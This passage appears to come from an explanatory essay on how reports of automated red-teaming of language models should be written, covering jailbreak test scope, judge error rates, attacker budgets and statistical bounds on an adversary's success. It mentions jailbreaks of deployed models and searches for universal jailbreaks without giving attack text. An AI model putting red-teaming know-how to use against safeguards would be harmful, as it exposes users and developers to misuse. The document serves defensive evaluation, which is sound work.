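In the capture-recapture example, the machine missed 28 of the 40 failures that people found, so 70% of those failures would remain after developers fixed the machine's findings one by one. This percentage may be the most useful number when the concern is a strategic adversary. It is also simpler, since it doesn't require estimating the total number of failures or assuming that the two searches are independent.

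### What a test report would need to state

Readers can't put a bound on what a person could do by knowing only that an automated attacker failed. They also need enough detail to compare the tested attacker with the person.

The report should identify the exact model version, its settings and the safeguards around it. Even small differences can matter, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates. Developers also change systems during testing. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK institute jailbroke GPT‑5.5, but according to The Decoder the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

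An evaluation report should list the harmful goals, the places where the attacker could write and the rule for what counted as a success. Successful attacks differ in severity, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. The report should also include the judge's measured errors. In the study of identically trained models, only about half to 60% of the cases the judge flagged as vulnerable really were. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses experts to check a sample for false alarms and reports how often a success can be repeated.

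A test report should describe the attacker in as much detail as the target. It should state which model the attacker started from, whether it trained against this version of the target, what it could see, how many fresh runs the testers made, when they stopped, and how much computation and staff time they used. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.6 gives part of this information. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks before release. The two efforts may have overlapped in time, so this doesn't prove that the automated search missed them, but it shows why a large budget alone isn't reassuring.

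Reports should give results separately for each scenario and each budget, because an adversary will choose the weakest scenario. If 30 independent attackers all fail on a scenario, the chance that another attacker of the same kind would succeed is at most about 10%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to a human adversary only if they have no more budget, information or skill than the tested attackers.

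Some people will bring an attack or a goal that the test didn't cover. If s is the chance that an adversary does so, and the tester assumes that such an adversary always succeeds, the overall chance of success is at most

(1 − s) · u + s

With u at 10% and s at 20%, the bound is 28%. Running 3,000 attackers instead of 30 would reduce u to about 0.1%, but the bound would only fall to about 20%. Beyond a certain point, more runs of the same attacker barely lower the bound, and the developer has to reduce s by testing other goals and other kinds of attack.

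No automated attacker can measure s on its own, so the report also needs results from people who worked separately on the same target. It should list the scenarios they broke, the kind of attack they used in each, and whether the automated attacker had found it too. These people should have skills and tools similar to the adversary's and be free to choose their own goals. For example, a developer could write that 30 fresh automated attackers with 5,000 queries each failed on all 50 scenarios. It could add that 20 experts, with 40 hours each and the same automated attacker to help them, broke two of those scenarios, both by a method that the automated attacker never tried.
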